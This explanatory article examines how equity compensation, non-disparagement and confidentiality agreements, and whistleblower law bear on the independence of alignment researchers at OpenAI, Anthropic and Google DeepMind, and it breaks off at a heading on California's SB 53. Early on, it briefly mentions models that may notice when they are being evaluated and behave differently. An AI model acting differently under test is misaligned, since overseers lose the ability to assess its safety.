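# Equity, non-disparagement agreements and the independence of alignment researchers employed by AI developers

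## How alignment researchers at AI developers are paid and what they sign

Alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, or on testing whether they do. Many work for developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable ("frontier") AI models. A developer usually pays its researchers partly in equity, meaning a share of ownership, and has them sign agreements that limit what they may say. Both practices are ordinary in the technology industry. They matter more here because governments, journalists and the public rely on these researchers to learn whether a new AI system is safe, and reporting a concern could cost the company and everyone who holds its shares a great deal of money.

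Some alignment researchers train models to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Others do interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model, to find out why it gives the answers it gives. A third group runs evaluations, which test, for example, whether a model can help with a cyberattack or whether it behaves differently when it has signs that someone is testing it.

Outsiders see little of this directly. With a new model, a developer typically publishes a system card, which describes the safety tests and rates the risks. The rating appears under the company's name, and a reader cannot tell how many of the researchers behind it would have chosen a higher one. Developers also publish separate evaluation reports, and researchers write papers, post online and give interviews under their own names. Since 2026, outsiders have also been able to read the documents that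 a company must file before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic conceded in its draft prospectus, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, that its models might notice when they are being evaluated, and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Investors can sue a company over risks that its prospectus left out, so such a warning is weaker evidence of what Anthropic's researchers think than it may look.

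Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers, and estimates of how many of them work for AI developers differ widely. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts 604 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety, a somewhat broader field than alignment. It places 90 of them, or about 15 per cent, at four developers: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. The author based these numbers on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and called the result an intuitive guess. One commenter replied that DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people.

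A second count, by Olson (2026) in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, was far higher. As *Safety's rounding error* relays it, she counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, where the other count found 15. Most of that gap is probably because "safety" can include content moderation and policy work as well as alignment research. Using 373 instead of 90 raises the developers' share of the field to about two fifths, but that calculation mixes two definitions and two years. The share is therefore somewhere between a seventh and two fifths, with no good reason to prefer a figure in the middle. Headcount also understates the developers' position, because their staff can examine models that nobody outside has seen yet.

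### The pay package

Salary is the simple part: cash, which arrives whatever happens to the company's value, for as long as the job lasts.

A stock option is a right to buy a share at a price the company sets when it grants the option, called the exercise price. The holder profits if the share becomes worth more than that. *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, in The Business Times, gives an average exercise price of $2.91 for Anthropic options outstanding at the end of September 2026. The company listed in November at $83 a share, so an option with that exercise price was worth about $80 before tax. At the end of 2023, the average exercise price was 52 cents. An option is worth nothing if the share never rises above the exercise price, so a modest fall in the share price is a greater risk to a late joiner whose exercise price is close to the current share price than to a colleague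 who joined early.

A restricted stock unit is a promise to give an employee a share once certain conditions are met. The employee pays no exercise price, so the unit keeps some value as long as the share does. One condition is that the employee stays for a set period. Private companies often add another, that the company must first list or be sold, because staff would otherwise owe tax on shares they could not sell. Anthropic's accounts fit that pattern. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reported that the company would have booked $2.9 billion of accumulated expense on its restricted stock units if the listing had gone through on 30 June.

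For years OpenAI gave staff profit participation units instead of ordinary shares. These were claims on a portion of the future profits of its for-profit arm. They worked much like equity, since staff earned them over time and could sell some when the company arranged a sale. In October 2025 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must by law weigh its stated mission alongside profit. Taylor (2025) announced the change on behalf of OpenAI's board in *Built to benefit everyone*. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the result as conventional equity, with all stockholders sharing proportionally in any rise in value. Readers still need the older term to understand earlier material about OpenAI, including the exit agreements that threatened departing employees' units until the company backed down in May 2024.

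Employees do not own all this on their first day. Equity vests, which means that they earn it in instalments under a schedule in their contract. A common schedule in American technology companies runs for four years and starts with a "cliff", a first threshold before which nothing vests at all. Take an invented researcher with 4,800 restricted stock units, a one-year cliff and monthly vesting after that:

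- If she leaves after eleven months, she keeps nothing.
- If she leaves after twelve months, she keeps 1,200 units, a quarter of the grant.
- From then on she earns 100 a month, so that leaving after thirty months means keeping 3,000 and losing 1,800.

Employers can shorten or drop the vesting cliff. They often make new grants to staff who stay, so a long-serving researcher may always have some unvested equity. Vested equity normally remains the employee's after she leaves, but many option plans give her only a few months to pay the exercise price before she loses the option. Vested options accounted for about three fifths of the paper gain on Anthropic's options at the end of September 2026, based on figures in The Business Times.

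Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, because there is no open market for them and the company can usually block a private sale. The main way to sell them is through a tender offer, an organised sale in which holders may sell some of their equity at a set price to the company or to investors. In May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, Anthropic let current and former employees with at least two years' service sell up to 20 per cent of their shares, with a limit of $2 million each. The limit meant that someone with $20 million in shares could sell only a tenth of them.

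*OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) lists OpenAI tender offers of $1.5 billion in November 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in 2026. Investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank bought the shares in the first two, and OpenAI itself bought them in the third. The company decides whether, when and on what terms a sale happens, so an employee who needs cash has to wait for one. Employees who sell early can also miss a later rise in the share price. Anthropic's tender offer of April 2026 paid $25.91 a share (International Business Times UK), less than a third of the listing price seven months later.

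The other way for staff to turn shares into cash is to sell them after a public listing, when anyone can trade the shares on an exchange. Staff are first subject to a lock-up, which Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* defines as an agreement not to sell for a fixed period after the listing. At Anthropic, employees other than the founders may sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading and up to another 35 per cent after the results for fiscal 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that after these two opportunities to sell, most employees must use a trading plan, a written commitment to the number of shares, the price and the date of a sale. US rules require at least 30 days between making the plan and selling, and Anthropic requires 60 for many of its employees.

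Such plans guard against insider trading. They also prevent a researcher who finds an alarming test result from selling her shares before it becomes public. She and everyone she would have to persuade that the result is serious remain exposed to any effect of the news on the share price.

At the end of 2026, a Google DeepMind researcher's shares were easier to sell than an OpenAI researcher's, and their value depended less on any one AI model. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which was publicly traded long before the AI boom and earns most of its money from other businesses. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing in June without naming a date, and in November it was still raising private money, as Deutscher reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

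### What researchers sign

New employees sign a confidentiality agreement, promising not to disclose the company's non-public information. At an AI developer, this covers training methods, product plans and unpublished safety test results. Some agreement of this kind is hard to avoid, because a company that could not trust its staff with secrets would stop showing them its models. The agreement normally still applies after an employee leaves.

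An employer may offer a departing employee a general release, in which the employee gives up legal claims against the company, such as claims for unpaid wages or unfair dismissal, usually in return for money. The release itself does not restrict criticism of the company. But employers often put other promises in the same document, and an employee who wants the money must accept them all.

One of those promises may be a non-disparagement clause, under which the signer agrees not to criticise the company, even with information that is true or already public. Such a clause can also appear in the original employment contract. People often confuse it with confidentiality, but the two forbid different things. Suppose a former researcher writes:

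> "Anyone who reads the company's own system card can see that it released its last model too early."

An alignment researcher who criticises an AI developer using only its public system card and her own opinions keeps her confidentiality agreement with the company, but breaks any non-disparagement clause she has signed. A post praising an unreleased model's results in last week's tests would break confidentiality without disparaging anyone.

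A researcher bound only by a confidentiality agreement can still say she thinks the company is reckless, though she may not be able to give her best evidence. A non-disparagement clause may also bar her from stating that opinion, so outsiders can't take her silence as a sign that she has no criticism.

### How employment can distort what outsiders hear

Suppose ten alignment researchers at a developer assess a new model, and six think the risk is low while four think it is high. Outsiders could hear only that the risk is low for more than one reason.

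Suppression occurs if the four doubters keep quiet because of what they signed, or because they fear for their jobs and unvested shares. The doubt still exists inside the company, and a confidential survey might find it. Bias occurs if the four sincerely come to believe the view that suits their employer. A survey would then find no doubt, since all ten believe what they say, and the four may not realize that anything other than the evidence changed their minds. Selection occurs if the four resigned last year or never applied. The six who remain can all be candid and unbiased and still give an unrepresentative picture of what people with their expertise think.

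Jan Leike, a prominent alignment researcher, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and, according to Fortune (2025), criticised OpenAI as he left for putting "shiny products" before safety. His move shows how selection can change the balance of opinion among a company's staff without anyone changing their mind. OpenAI had one critic fewer, and Anthropic had one more employee with doubts about OpenAI. Selection can also favour people who are more worried about safety. Fortune suggests that Anthropic's commitment to safety attracted some of its engineers, and people who choose an employer for that reason may well worry more than the average engineer.

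Suppression, bias and selection need to be distinguished because a remedy for one can leave another unchanged. Releasing every researcher from non-disparagement clauses would reduce suppression, but it would not change the views of a researcher who has talked herself into optimism. Paying safety staff in cash instead of equity weakens one motive for bias but does not bring back people who have left. A measure that reduces one problem can also worsen another. Two years of unvested shares give a doubter a reason to stay, which limits selection, but also a reason to keep her doubts to herself while she is there.

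"Independent" also has two distinct senses. Independence from interest means that a researcher has nothing to gain or lose by which answer she gives. Independence between opinions is the degree to which several people's errors have no common cause. Fifty researchers who owned no equity would still lack the second kind if they had all relied on the same faulty test.

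## OpenAI's exit agreements and their reversal in May 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees choose between promising never to criticise the company and risking equity they had already earned. Those who signed the agreement also had to keep its existence secret. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), published by the news site Vox on 17 May 2024, made the agreement public. A second Vox report, on 22 May, reproduced some of the documents behind the agreement. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI had apologised, promised to drop the non-disparagement clause and begun releasing people who had signed it.

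Suppression at an AI developer is usually hard to demonstrate because the people who could describe it are keeping quiet. In this case, OpenAI's own letters and emails are available, so the evidence is not limited to what unhappy former staff remember.

### How the papers worked

OpenAI staff at the time held profit participation units instead of shares, and often expected them to make up most of their pay. A separate holding company administered the units, and its incorporation documents said that departing employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days. New employees accepted this condition in the paperwork they signed when they joined, and few seem to have thought much about it. Even someone who read the condition carefully had no reason to expect the release to restrict criticism of the company, because general releases do not ordinarily do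 so.

When employees with vested units left, OpenAI repeated the condition in a separation letter, telling them to sign a release "within 60 days in order to retain such Units". The release required them to promise never to criticise OpenAI and not to reveal that the agreement existed. Such documents do not normally include either promise. OpenAI paid them nothing extra in exchange. The legal "consideration" for their promises was that they could keep units that had already vested.

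In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI's exit documents expired after seven days. When one departing employee asked for another week to study them, an OpenAI representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and added that this was true for everyone.

A departing employee who let the seven days pass could use the remaining 53 days to save her units only if OpenAI agreed to reissue the document it had withdrawn. A week is very little time to find an employment lawyer and get advice on a long agreement. Vox asked four specialists in employment and labour law about the company's conduct. One of them, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

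A court might well have refused to enforce the non-disparagement clause. The onboarding documents had mentioned only a general release, and contract law usually requires each side to give something new in return for a new promise. OpenAI could have replied that the units had always been conditional, so letting departing employees keep them counted as something new. No public ruling settled the question. The argument was of little practical help to departing employees, because they had seven days to decide whether to sign and a court case might have taken years.

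The secrecy requirement helps explain how the practice stayed hidden. Anyone who had signed broke the agreement by mentioning it, and anyone who wanted to remain free to mention it expected to lose their equity. A former employee who signed has since provided some confirmation. In a discussion of *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online list of former staff who its compilers thought might be bound by the agreement, this person described signing "the secret general release containing the non-disparagement clause".

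Because the exit agreements were secret, outsiders also had to guess what departing staff really thought. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-leader of its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, resigned in the week of Piper's article. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial". Readers would have taken this as his opinion unless they knew about the exit agreement, in which case they could not tell whether he believed it or it was the only kind of statement he could safely make.

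Piper presented the agreement as the reason former employees were so quiet, which is probably right for many of them but does not fit everyone. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, at first wrote only that he had resigned, but he publicly criticised OpenAI's safety culture a few days later, before Piper's article appeared. He may not have signed, or may have accepted the risk. Some departing employees also say nothing for the first few days because they have not yet decided what to do.

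### Cancelling equity or blocking its sale

According to Vox, one former employee refused the first agreement and took legal advice. OpenAI then changed its threat. It had warned him that it could cancel his units, but now told him that unless he signed he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in any other sale that OpenAI might arrange while it remained a private company.

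The incorporation papers gave OpenAI full discretion to decide who could sell in a tender offer and to reduce the vested units of anyone it dismissed to zero. A departing employee who successfully challenged the 60-day condition would therefore still have had reason to worry about their equity.

Take an invented researcher who left in spring 2024 with 1,000 vested units, worth $2,000 each at the latest tender price:

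- If OpenAI cancelled her units, she would own nothing.
- If OpenAI shut her out of tender offers, she would still own 1,000 units worth $2 million on paper, but she would have no practical way to sell them.

In the second case, the company could truthfully say that it had never clawed back her vested equity, and its records would still list her as the owner. But she would have no money from the units to pay a mortgage or a lawyer. Exclusion was probably also easier to defend in court than cancellation, since OpenAI would only have declined to invite her to a sale that it had no duty to hold.

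Exclusion would have been the milder penalty in the long run, because the threat applied only while OpenAI was private and she could still hope to sell after a public listing. But OpenAI had still not listed in November 2026, and by then she would have missed three large tender offers. Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (2026) reports that more than 600 current and former employees sold in the October 2025 offer, which works out at almost $11 million each on average. About 75 of them reached the $30 million limit, so the others averaged about $8 million.

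Nobody has shown that OpenAI carried out the threat. Vox found the threat in one man's papers and could not establish who had authorised it. When Vox asked whether OpenAI had excluded anyone from selling, or planned to, a spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they now worked. The spokesperson did not say what happened to people who refused to sign.

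The reply was incomplete even about people who changed employer. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's earlier tender offers had made it harder for former employees to take part and had penalised those who joined competitors. Both accounts can be true if the penalty affected something other than the price, such as how much a former employee could sell.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

According to Vox, most departing employees whom OpenAI pressed to sign gave in. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined in 2022 as a governance researcher, refused. His job was to forecast AI progress, so he was not an alignment researcher in the strict sense. In 2023 he urged Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to "pivot to safety", according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. By Kokotajlo's account, Altman claimed to agree but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and told his team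 that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

Kokotajlo told the New York Times that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, and that he had been prepared to forfeit all of it. Time put its value at about $2 million. When he first discussed the matter online that spring, he wrote that he was unsure how to value the equity, but that it would probably have made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He confirmed to a reader that this meant the family had about $15 left for every $85 he gave up. If $1.7 million was 85 per cent, the rest came to about $300,000. The estimates differ partly because the units had no market price, only the price OpenAI had set at its last tender offer.

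After refusing to sign, he still owed OpenAI the confidentiality he had promised when he joined. But he had not agreed to avoid criticising the company or to keep the exit agreement secret, so he could tell outsiders what it had asked him to sign. He explained that he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI later, and that he did not yet know what he would want to say.

By June he had used that freedom to help organise the open letter "A Right to Warn" and to tell the New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing to be the first" to build human-level AI. A former colleague still bound by the exit agreement would have broken it by making the same remark.

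Piper reported in May that Kokotajlo had surrendered his equity, as he believed at the time. OpenAI then announced that it had not cancelled anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. By OpenAI's account, then, he kept his. His refusal to sign is still good evidence that he was sincere, because he expected it to lose him most of what his family owned.

### The company's explanation and its own papers

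OpenAI reversed its position in less than a week, but parts of the story go back years:

- 2019: OpenAI's papers begin to include the provision on cancelling equity, according to a later message to staff from Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer.
- 10 April 2023: Altman signs the incorporation papers of the company that holds staff equity.
- About April 2024: OpenAI staff notice the provision, again according to Kwon.
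- 17 May 2024: Piper reveals the exit agreement. OpenAI responds that it has never cancelled vested equity and will not do so when people refuse to sign.
- 18 May: Altman apologises on the social network X and writes that he "did not know this was happening".
- 22 May: Vox publishes the papers, including Altman's signature. OpenAI promises to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers.
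- 23 May: news emerges of a memo in which OpenAI tells former employees that their vested units are safe and that it will not enforce the clauses.

The published documents don't contradict OpenAI's claim that it had never taken back vested equity, but its promise not to do so in future is harder to reconcile with them. Sources close to the company told Piper that this was a change of policy. When she asked a spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." Yet that same spring, OpenAI representatives had warned departing employees in writing that refusing to sign could affect their equity. Either the policy had just changed or OpenAI had been making threats it never intended to carry out, but the effect was the same for someone with seven days to decide whether to sign.

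Altman's claim of ignorance remains in dispute. The incorporation papers contained the 60-day condition and the power to keep people out of tender offers, and all three signatures on the page that Piper checked were his. Gizmodo took the documents as a sign that Altman did know. The signatures do not prove this, since chief executives sign long legal documents that other people have drafted and may not read every clause. They do show that he had the chance to know and was formally responsible. OpenAI did not answer Vox's question about the apparent contradiction.

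Kwon's position is more awkward because his signature was on a separation letter that stated the condition plainly. He told staff that the team had caught the provision about a month earlier, and he took the blame for not catching it sooner. But a clause is easier to miss in a set of incorporation papers than in a letter telling people what they must sign to keep their equity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement itself. None of this shows when each man understood how the documents affected departing employees. Vox says only that the emails pressing these employees to sign were sent that spring, so some may have been sent after the company had noticed the problem.

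A more serious accusation followed in April 2025, when twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov accused Altman in an attached declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices and how involved he was in them. Markov may have had evidence that outsiders lack, but he had also moved to Anthropic, a direct competitor. No court has confirmed his allegation.

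OpenAI's memo went further than Altman's first apology. On 18 May, he had promised that the company would not take vested equity and said that it was already fixing its standard exit papers. He had also offered to fix the old agreement of any worried former employee who contacted him. The memo applied to former employees without their having to ask, whether or not they had signed, and also covered promises not to recruit former colleagues. Several people publicly confirmed that they had received it.

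In its public statement of 22 May, OpenAI said it would release former employees from their non-disparagement obligations "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to disparage them. One reason to treat mutual agreements differently is that a former employee may want OpenAI's promise to stay in force. But people usually get mutual terms by negotiating, which senior staff and people in a dispute with the company are better placed to do. The exception may therefore have covered few people but included some of those with the most to disclose.

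The release also affected people who had gone on to evaluate AI developers from outside. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, reported that OpenAI had recently released her. Until then, she had been bound not to criticise a company whose models her field examines. Chris Painter of METR and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Safety Institute reported that they had not signed such an agreement, so having worked at OpenAI before 2024 does not by itself show that someone was under the clause.

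### Exit terms and tender offers since May 2024

Releasing people from the clause did not settle who could sell their equity. When Vox published its second report, OpenAI had not promised that people who had refused to sign the exit agreement or had criticised the company could sell. In June 2024, OpenAI told employees that it had changed its policy and that current and former staff could take part equally in its annual tender offers.

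Later sales give some evidence that the change was real. Before the tender offer to SoftBank at the end of 2024, Fortune noted that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, its president Daniela Amodei and its head of policy Jack Clark might be able to sell any OpenAI shares they still owned. All three had left OpenAI and now ran its closest rival, so a rule that let them sell would hardly penalise people for joining a competitor. Fortune did not report that they had sold, however. Former employees were also among the more than 600 people who sold shares in October 2025, but that total does not separate them from current staff, so it does not show whether the two groups sold on equal terms.

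OpenAI replaced the old units with conventional stock that same month, so current employees do not hold the instrument that the 2023 papers described. OpenAI's present power over who may sell and when depends on the terms of the new stock.

Fortune (2025) reported in December that OpenAI had ended a vesting restriction for new hires, so new researchers have vested equity to lose sooner. The threat behind the old exit agreements worked only on people with vested equity. One former employee in the *Canaries* discussion had left before the vesting cliff and never faced a non-disparagement agreement.

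Recent leavers have said unflattering things in public. Andrew Ho, a researcher, left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months. *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that within a day he was advising his former colleagues to sell what they could, because he thought frontier AI companies were overvalued. A company about to sell shares to the public would not welcome that advice from someone who had just left. His openness is consistent with OpenAI's promise to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, though one case cannot establish what every leaver signs.

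Ho also had about $700,000 in OpenAI shares, which he described as a huge proportion of his net worth. He could not sell them until after the company listed and a lock-up expired. Equal treatment in tender offers evidently does not mean that every former employee can sell immediately. Ho was free to call OpenAI overvalued, but if investors believed him and the share price fell before he could sell, he would lose money.

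Some former staff keep their OpenAI equity after moving to another developer. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI, still owned equity in it when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his Anthropic equity vested.

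## Finding out what a researcher is free to say

Andrew Ho and Jacob Coxon criticised AI developers so bluntly on leaving that nobody had to ask whether a contract limited what they could say. Most alignment researchers are more guarded, and a reader who wants to know why has to find out what they have signed. The contracts are private, but researchers can describe them, employers publish policies about them, and several laws limit what the contracts can forbid.

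### Seven questions about a contract

The questions below start with the agreement that almost every researcher has signed and end with the laws that can override it.

1. Is there a confidentiality agreement? Assume so for anyone who has worked at a developer. It is more useful to ask how much it covers, since "non-public information" can include a test result, a launch date or the fact that a colleague objected.
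2. Is there a non-disparagement clause? A current employee can truthfully answer no and still face one later, because the clause often comes with the exit papers. People who have left recently are better placed to answer.
3. May the researcher disclose that the clause exists? If not, she cannot honestly answer the second question without breaking her agreement.
4. Is the clause mutual, binding the company too? If it is, the company may leave her out when it releases other former staff, as OpenAI did in May 2024. It need not do so, because a company can usually give up its own rights under a mutual clause and still keep its promise to her.
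5. Did she receive money for signing? An HR specialist told Fortune (2023) that companies have to offer compensation to get employees to sign, which is why these clauses usually come with severance pay. Payment makes the clause easier to enforce. The kind of payment also matters, because refusing a bonus is easier than giving up pay already earned.
6. Does the employer review what she publishes? A reviewer may only be checking for trade secrets, or may ask her to soften a conclusion. Papers that carry the company's name are more likely to have gone through review than posts on a personal account.
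7. Which law overrides any of this? That depends on where she works, what she wants to disclose and whom she wants to tell.

The simplest method is to ask the researcher, "Have you ever been under a non-disparagement clause, and until when?" If asked only whether she is under one now, a researcher whose former employer released her last month could truthfully answer no, even though the clause could explain why she kept quiet three years ago.

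Suppose that 100 people have left a company and 20 of them signed a secret non-disparagement clause. A journalist asks all 100 about it. Of the 20 who signed, two admit it and 18 decline to answer. Of the 80 who did not, 56 say so and 24 decline, perhaps on a lawyer's advice. So 18 of the 42 refusals come from people who signed, and a refusal raises the chance that a person signed from 20 per cent to 43 per cent. With these invented numbers, a refusal is a good reason for suspicion, but most of the people who refused had not signed the clause. Some of them may have declined to protect those who had, because if everyone who was free to answer did so, silence would reveal who had signed.

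Once a company has publicly told its former staff that they may disclose their agreements, a former employee's refusal to say whether they have a non-disparagement clause is weaker evidence that they have one. Someone with a clause can then answer as easily as someone without one, so those who still decline probably have other reasons.

Published policies are a second source. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, grades AI developers. As part of that grading, its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) recorded in November 2025 that OpenAI had a public whistleblowing policy and that Anthropic did not yet have one. Anthropic soon published a policy for reporting breaches of its own safety rules. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative in Berlin, found it promising but could not tell how it fitted with Anthropic's policies on other kinds of wrongdoing. The Information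 reported that when AIWI asked AI companies to publish their policies, one of them, which it did not name, sent a cease-and-desist letter.

Under OpenAI's unusually detailed *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff may report concerns to an outside authority, including a regulator or Congress, without telling the company first. They may also raise an "AI safety concern" internally when nobody has broken a law or a rule. The compliance team then checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, but OpenAI does not regard this as a formal investigation. The policy also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, "including media leaks", among its examples of misconduct. A researcher is therefore much safer giving an unpublished test result to a regulator than to a newspaper.

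AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rated OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI had reviewed the previous version and sent OpenAI its criticisms, so it was partly judging changes it had asked for. A good policy also doesn't determine what a contract allows. To know whether the company has given up its rights under the agreement she signed, a former employee needs a written release or a public statement that covers her.

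Legislators can also question a developer. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan wrote to Sam Altman to ask about OpenAI's whistleblower protections and conflict-of-interest rules. A company can decline to answer such a letter, but doing so is politically riskier than ignoring a blogger's questions.

### Anthropic's agreements in mid-2024

Shortly after OpenAI's reversal, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement agreements. He said he was confident, from private information, that it had offered at least one employee significant money to promise never to criticise the company or mention the promise. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had threatened vested equity. Habryka would not identify his source or estimate how many people had signed, so at that point readers had no evidence beyond his own account.

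Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the forum that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity. But he wrote that it had included such terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, and had been removing them since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed could now say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against people who raised safety concerns. He regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them.

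The terms of at least one agreement were clear. Neel Nanda confirmed in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had signed a secret non-disparagement clause when he left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months' work. He later posted the wording, in which each side promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other and to keep the agreement's terms and existence confidential. McCandlish then clarified that Anthropic was "not claiming" it had never offered such a confidential agreement. He may not have known the wording when he first replied, but anyone who read only that reply would have got the wrong impression.

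Nanda answers most of the seven questions in his account. The clause was mutual and secret. He had no equity to lose and received cash for signing. The agreement expressly allowed him to report crimes to the police and regulatory breaches to a regulator, and to make a "protected disclosure" under British employment law. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated some changes for him, but Nanda did not ask to remove the secrecy or the ban on criticism. He later wrote that he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered refusing to sign.

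The main difference from OpenAI was that someone in Nanda's position at Anthropic who refused would have missed a payment that was not yet his, while someone at OpenAI stood to lose equity he had already earned. Nanda's choice was freer, and he had professional advice in making it. For outsiders the effect was much the same, because both companies kept the clause secret.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many people signed non-disparagement agreements. Companies generally offer severance agreements to people they dismiss or lay off, or who negotiate their departure, so even a term included in every severance agreement could have applied to only a small share of the people who left. One employee who left in June 2023 reported that Anthropic had never offered him a non-disparagement agreement.

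OpenAI's remedy had covered criticism of any kind, but McCandlish's promise not to enforce Anthropic's clause covered only safety concerns. He invited people who were worried about their agreements to email the company. Nanda asked for a full release and got one. He then wrote that he was broadly a fan of Anthropic, though worried about its willingness to push AI capabilities forward. The clause had not been hiding a scandal in his case, but a former employee with more serious complaints might have been less comfortable asking for a release.

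Anthropic later put its position in writing in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company promises not to impose non-disparagement obligations that could discourage people from "publicly raising safety concerns". The July 2026 version covers job candidates and former employees as well as staff. Anthropic may still offer a non-disparagement clause, but the clause must allow people to raise safety concerns and must not be secret.

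This leaves some cases unclear. A former researcher who writes that a model is dangerous is plainly raising a safety concern, but one who accuses Anthropic of misleading legislators may or may not be. If she has signed a non-disparagement clause, she might stay silent rather than risk breaching it. The board can also change the policy, though Anthropic promises to publish any new version by the day it takes effect.

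### What the law protects

A law can help a researcher by making part of her contract unenforceable or by forbidding her employer to punish her. She may need both, because her employer might still fire her for speaking even if the clause that silenced her is void. The constitutional right to free speech in the United States wouldn't protect her from a private employer, since it restrains only the government.

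A hypothetical researcher runs evaluations at a developer in San Francisco. She thinks its latest model is dangerous and that the company should not have released it, although as far as she knows the release broke no law. She wants to publish an article about it that includes her unpublished test results.

#### Securities law

Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule has been in force since 2011 and applies to private companies as well as listed ones, because private companies also sell securities to investors.

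In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI. WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks* reports their complaint that the company's agreements contained no exemption for reporting securities violations. If they described the agreements correctly, the omission was serious even if OpenAI never enforced the terms, because an employee who reads a blanket ban may never contact the SEC. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The complaint was an allegation and does not show that OpenAI broke the rule.

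The rule would not protect the San Francisco researcher's article, because it covers communication with the SEC, not with newspapers, and a dangerous product is not in itself a securities violation. If the company had told investors that its tests found no serious risk while she had results showing the opposite, she could take those results to the SEC, whatever she had signed, but she still could not rely on the rule to publish them.

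#### The labour board's McLaren Macomb decision

The National Labor Relations Board enforces the right of American employees to act together over pay and working conditions. In February 2023 it ruled against McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital that had offered severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms to workers it was laying off. The board decided that merely offering such terms was unlawful because they could discourage people from using their rights.

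The decision protects speech connected with employees' shared interests at work, and the underlying law excludes supervisors and managers, which could rule out a researcher who leads a team. Steinhorn and Scorah (2023), in *Laid-off workers are calling out their former employers on social media*, read the decision too broadly when they took it to mean that employers could no longer put non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements.

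The ruling is also less secure than it first looked. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the result against the hospital without endorsing the board's broader reasoning, and in 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance based on a broad reading of the decision. Boards often overturn their predecessors' rulings after a change of president, so anyone relying on this one should have a lawyer check its current standing.

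The San Francisco researcher would probably get little from it, because her article is about danger to the public, not conditions for staff. She and her colleagues would have a better argument if they published a joint complaint that the company punished people for reporting bad test results.

#### California's limits on exit agreements

Section 12964.5 of California's Government Code forbids employers to use exit agreements to stop people disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. A non-disparagement clause that could have this effect must state that the signer may still discuss such acts, including conduct she has reason to believe is unlawful. The employer must also tell a departing employee that she may consult a lawyer and give her at least five business days to do so. The seven-day deadline OpenAI set in 2024 would normally have included five business days, so its length, though harsh,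 may have been legal.

The section took its current form in 2022. It would protect the researcher if she disclosed harassment, fraud or another act she reasonably thought was illegal. She says the release was lawful, so a non-disparagement clause could still apply to her article.

#### California's SB 53

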